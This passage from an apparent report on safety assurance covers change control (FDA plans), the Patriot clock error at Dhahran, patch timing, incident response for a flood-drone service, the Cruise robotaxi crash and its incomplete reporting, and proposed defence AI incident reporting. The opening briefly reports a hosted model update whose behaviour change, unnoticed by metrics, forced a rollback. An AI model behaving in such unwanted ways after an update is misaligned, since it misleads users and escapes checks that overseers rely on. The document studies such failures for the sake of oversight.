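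Staff changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the harm quickly. The next day they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The company said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches, even when the metrics looked good.

The testers' unease is the most useful detail for someone writing a plan. A plan can give experienced users the right to delay a release by describing a concern, and set a deadline for somebody to turn that concern into a test. Otherwise, a measured improvement will usually outweigh a concern that nobody has tested. The case also shows that checking a hosted model against a fixed set of questions can miss a change in its behavior. Customers whose questions all had factual answers could have seen no difference.

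### Changes approved in advance

Reviewing every retrained model from scratch is slow. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can avoid this by reviewing a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled device software in December 2024.

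The guidance divides the plan into three parts. The flood service could borrow the structure for retraining its daytime model:

| Part | What the manufacturer provides | Flood example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | Retrain the same type of model on more winter footage, for the same cameras and mission |
| Modification protocol | How it will manage data, retrain, evaluate performance and release updates, with acceptance criteria | At most 22 misses among 630 people in fresh independent footage, limits on false alarms, and a separate limit for people in water |
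| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, of the changes in combination, and how the protocol controls the risks | More people found in winter, but perhaps more false alarms in summer |

Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make a listed change without a new marketing submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the device meets the criteria. Such changes might include retraining to improve accuracy, or accepting images from additional scanners of a similar type. They must keep the device within its intended use. A significant change outside the plan needs the usual review, and a change to the plan itself generally does too.

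This approach makes it harder to move the pass mark after seeing the result, and it lets a manufacturer correct a known weakness sooner. However, it suits changes that people can specify and measure in advance, so it would cover retraining the daytime model but not the move to night flights. It also wouldn't cover a new threat or a coordinator's longer shift, which can invalidate evidence even if the software stays the same.

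Other fields may also lack an equivalent of the FDA. A regulator that can demand data and take enforcement action gives the manufacturer a reason to follow its own protocol. If the flood service copies this kind of protocol without an independent reviewer, the people who want the update could write the criteria, run the tests and approve the result. Developers of general-purpose models may also be unable to list the uses that a change will affect.

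### The Patriot at Dhahran

A change in use can be dangerous even when the software stays the same. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to an assumption about how long the system would run.

Engineers designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles. They expected crews to move often to avoid detection and to operate for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, crews faced much faster missiles from fixed positions, and the battery at Dhahran had run continuously for over 100 hours.

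The computer counted time in tenths of a second, then converted the count to seconds. Its 24-bit registers couldn't represent one tenth exactly, so it lost about 0.000000095 seconds per count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error was about 0.3433 seconds. The system used the time to predict where a missile would appear next, and its radar processed only signals from that area, called the range gate. At about 2,000 metres per second, the speed implied by GAO's figures, the gate was off by about 687 metres.

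| Hours of continuous running | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Army had received a warning two weeks earlier, on 11 February, when Israeli data showed that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Project officials said that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. Since the error grew steadily, that would happen after about 20 hours (8 × 50 / 20). Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and wrote a correction, but they didn't calculate this limit. They assumed that other crews weren't running their systems for so long.

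The corrected software was ready on 16 February. On 21 February the project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because wartime transport took time to arrange.

Crews could already fix the problem temporarily by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock. Restarting every eight hours would have taken at most 90 seconds in 28,800, or about 0.3% of operating time. It would have avoided the large tracking error, though nobody can know whether the battery would then have destroyed the Scud.

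A useful reassessment trigger would have been "any battery that runs for more than eight hours", with an instruction to restart it until the correction arrived. Crews could have followed that instruction without knowing what a range gate was. They also needed a way to report how they were using the system. American commanders had declined to attach external data recorders because they feared these might cause an unexpected shutdown, so the project office depended on Israeli recordings. GAO notes that the office changed the software six times during the conflict, and each installation took a battery out of action for at least an hour or two.

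### The cost of a hurried patch

A fix can arrive too late, as it did at Dhahran, but a patch installed in a hurry can itself cause an outage. Suppose the flood service learns of a security flaw in its control-room software, and the supplier sends a patch that nobody has tested on the service's own computers.

Whether to test the patch first depends partly on how likely attackers are to break in during testing. As a rough example, the patch might have a 10% chance of causing an outage if installed untested, and a 1% chance after two days of testing. If attackers have a 0.5% chance of breaking in each day, waiting adds about one percentage point of break-in risk and reduces the outage risk by nine points. The service should then test first if a break-in and an outage would be equally harmful, but installing the patch immediately could be better if a break-in would be much worse.

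If the daily chance of a break-in is 5%, waiting adds almost ten percentage points to the risk and loses its advantage. The same is true at 0.5% if a break-in would do ten times as much harm as an outage. In a dry week the service can install the patch at once and tolerate an outage, but an outage during a flood could kill people.

An emergency procedure can reduce both the risk of rushing a change and the risk of delaying it. The service might disconnect the vulnerable computer from the internet, patch a spare machine first, and run a one-hour test of video, flags and alarms. The duty officer can then approve temporary use, with the old configuration ready to restore. The full tests should follow within a set number of days, and the approval should lapse if nobody completes them by then.

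### What to do after an incident

Suppose a boat crew finds a family on a roof that a drone filmed three hours earlier. The family members are wearing grey emergency ponchos, and nobody has seen a flag for them. They are cold but unhurt. The crew should still report the incident, because the same failure on a colder night could kill someone.

*Reporting* should take a few minutes. The crew gives the time, the street and what they saw, and the duty officer adds which drone, model version and alert threshold were in use. The form should separate observations from explanations. If the crew wasn't in the control room, "No flag appeared" is an explanation and could be wrong.

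*Containment* should begin before anyone knows the cause. The duty officer tells the coordinator to have someone review footage of other unflagged streets, and sends boats wherever people may still be waiting. The officer also saves the video and logs before the computers overwrite them. If the fault could affect every flight, somebody has to decide whether to restrict use, roll back to an earlier version or ground the drones. Rolling back before copying the logs may destroy the evidence needed to find the cause.

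For *cause analysis*, investigators can trace the family's image through the system, checking whether the drone recorded it, the frames reached the control room, the model produced a flag and the screen displayed it. If running the saved video through the same version now produces a flag, the radio link or an overloaded computer is a likely cause. If the model produces a flag only at a lower alert threshold, the threshold was too high for this case. If no reasonable threshold produces a flag, testers can film volunteers in grey ponchos and in other clothes on the same roof.

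Investigators should also ask why other safeguards failed. For example, the coordinator may have stopped watching unflagged footage because two telephones were ringing, which retraining the model on images of ponchos wouldn't fix.

*Correction* then involves more than changing the software. The team adds the ponchos to the hazard log, revises the probability of a missed person and records the objection in the assurance case. Until testers have measured the miss rate for people in ponchos, the claim about visible people should exclude people in ponchos, and the boats should search for them in other ways. The team also tells the supplier about the problem, because other customers may use the same model. An incident should stay open until someone has checked that the correction works, even if the supplier has delivered it.

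### The Cruise crash

A robotaxi crash shows how both the automatic response and the reporting can go wrong. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

Cruise commissioned investigations by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent, and published their reports in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car pulled out of traffic as a safety response, which can be sensible after a minor side impact but here caused further injury. In hazard analysis, this is an instruction given in a situation where it causes harm. A flood drone that lands automatically after losing contact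 poses the same kind of hazard if people are below it.

Cruise's reporting made matters worse. Its staff played a video of the crash for regulators but did not point out the dragging, and poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings. Cruise's initial written reports to the federal road safety regulator also left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, among other failings.

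California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In November the company recalled the software in 950 vehicles so they would stay still after certain crashes. It later paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000 over its reporting. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

An incident procedure should require a written statement of the worst known harm and of every action the system took afterwards. It should also require someone to correct earlier reports when investigators learn more. A video isn't enough, since a viewer may not know where to look or may never see the crucial seconds.

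### The proposed defence reporting programme

The United States has no comprehensive federal programme for reporting AI incidents (Brown, Joe and colleagues, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, June 2026). In May 2026, the House Armed Services Committee published draft text for a programme covering the Department of Defense.

Its definition of an incident includes harm, operation outside approved limits, and a material loss of mission performance in real or realistic conditions. It also includes near misses that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. A reconnaissance drone that repeatedly failed to detect convoys could count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, although MIL-STD-882E would not count this as a mishap.

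Under the draft, a designated official would sort reports by whether they need a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For department-wide incidents, the department would require a corrective action plan and a check that its measures were in place before people continued using the system. An assurance plan should also require evidence that the measures work, which is a stronger test.

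The draft would also protect people who report in good faith from retaliation "on the basis of that report alone". Brown and colleagues warn that this may reassure contractors less than they hope. They also think broad reporting duties could make companies hesitant to share unfinished models with the government, which would give testers fewer chances to find faults early.

The programme is not yet law, as Congress had enacted neither the House nor the Senate defence bill by early December 2026. MeriTalk listed the programme among the provisions of the bill that the House committee approved on 4 June by 44 votes to 12. The House passed an amended bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, a week after a Senate vote to move towards debating its own version failed (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National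 Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a Senate committee version.

Vincent reports that a separate Senate bill would require contractors with defence AI deals worth at least $100 million to disclose national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours. They would have to report a vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding it to be material. A small company that supplies one classifier could fall below the threshold, so the buyer would still need reporting terms in the contract.

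### Keeping the assurance case current

Someone should reread the assurance case after every change or incident described here, but research suggests that this is hard to sustain. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Cârlan and Gallina which found that upkeep is largely manual, costly and prone to error. Existing methods for tracing the effects of a change also tend to be too pessimistic, and most handle only a narrow range of changes.

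Pessimism sounds safe, but it can waste the effort that a real problem needs. If changing a lens cover marks 45 of 50 pieces of evidence as doubtful, the team may stop taking the marks seriously. A method that is too optimistic would leave invalid evidence in the case, which is worse. The team needs a record of what each piece of evidence depends on:

| Evidence | Depends on | Recheck when |
|---|---|---|
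| Independent test of the daytime model | Model file, alert threshold, camera, mix of conditions | Any of these changes |
| Trials with coordinators | Screen design, number of viewers, length of shift | The rota or the screen changes |
| Full exercise | Boats, radio link, procedures, type of flood | The service changes equipment or moves to a new district |
| Trial of the alarm for stopped detection | Control-room software | After every patch |

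With such a list, the team can see that a new rota means rechecking the coordinator trials but not the test of the model. A spreadsheet is enough for a few dozen items, as long as someone updates it whenever the team adds evidence.

Abeywickrama and colleagues automate part of this work. Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, measuring radiation. One tool checks whether the robot's design follows its rules, and another calculates the probability of various outcomes. When the requirements or results in the second tool change, their software rewrites the corresponding parts of the assurance argument. People still have to link the first tool's results by hand.

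The researchers also propose monitors that would reopen a claim when an assumption fails in service. Each claim would include an estimate of the cost of renewing its evidence, and after a change the system would classify claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. They have built only the design-stage part, so their demonstration shows that software can keep an argument consistent with certain calculations, but not that the approach catches harmful changes in a working robot.

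Automation is also limited by what it can observe. Lee and colleagues propose linking safety cases to live measurements and updating them with each round of testing, but they note that suppliers may change a model without the system owner's control or notice. Software can't mark a test as out of date if it isn't notified that the model has changed. It could also produce a safety case with a new date but old assumptions, as would have happened at Dhahran if the computer had kept reporting that its calculations were correct for an eight-hour run.

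A person should approve any change that software proposes to a claim, its operating limits or the reasoning behind it. Software can safely insert a new test result and flag the claims that depend on it. For example, if a claim limits the miss rate to 5% and the measured rate rises from 3% to 6%, the software should mark the claim as failed. It should not be able to make the claim pass again by raising the limit to 7%.
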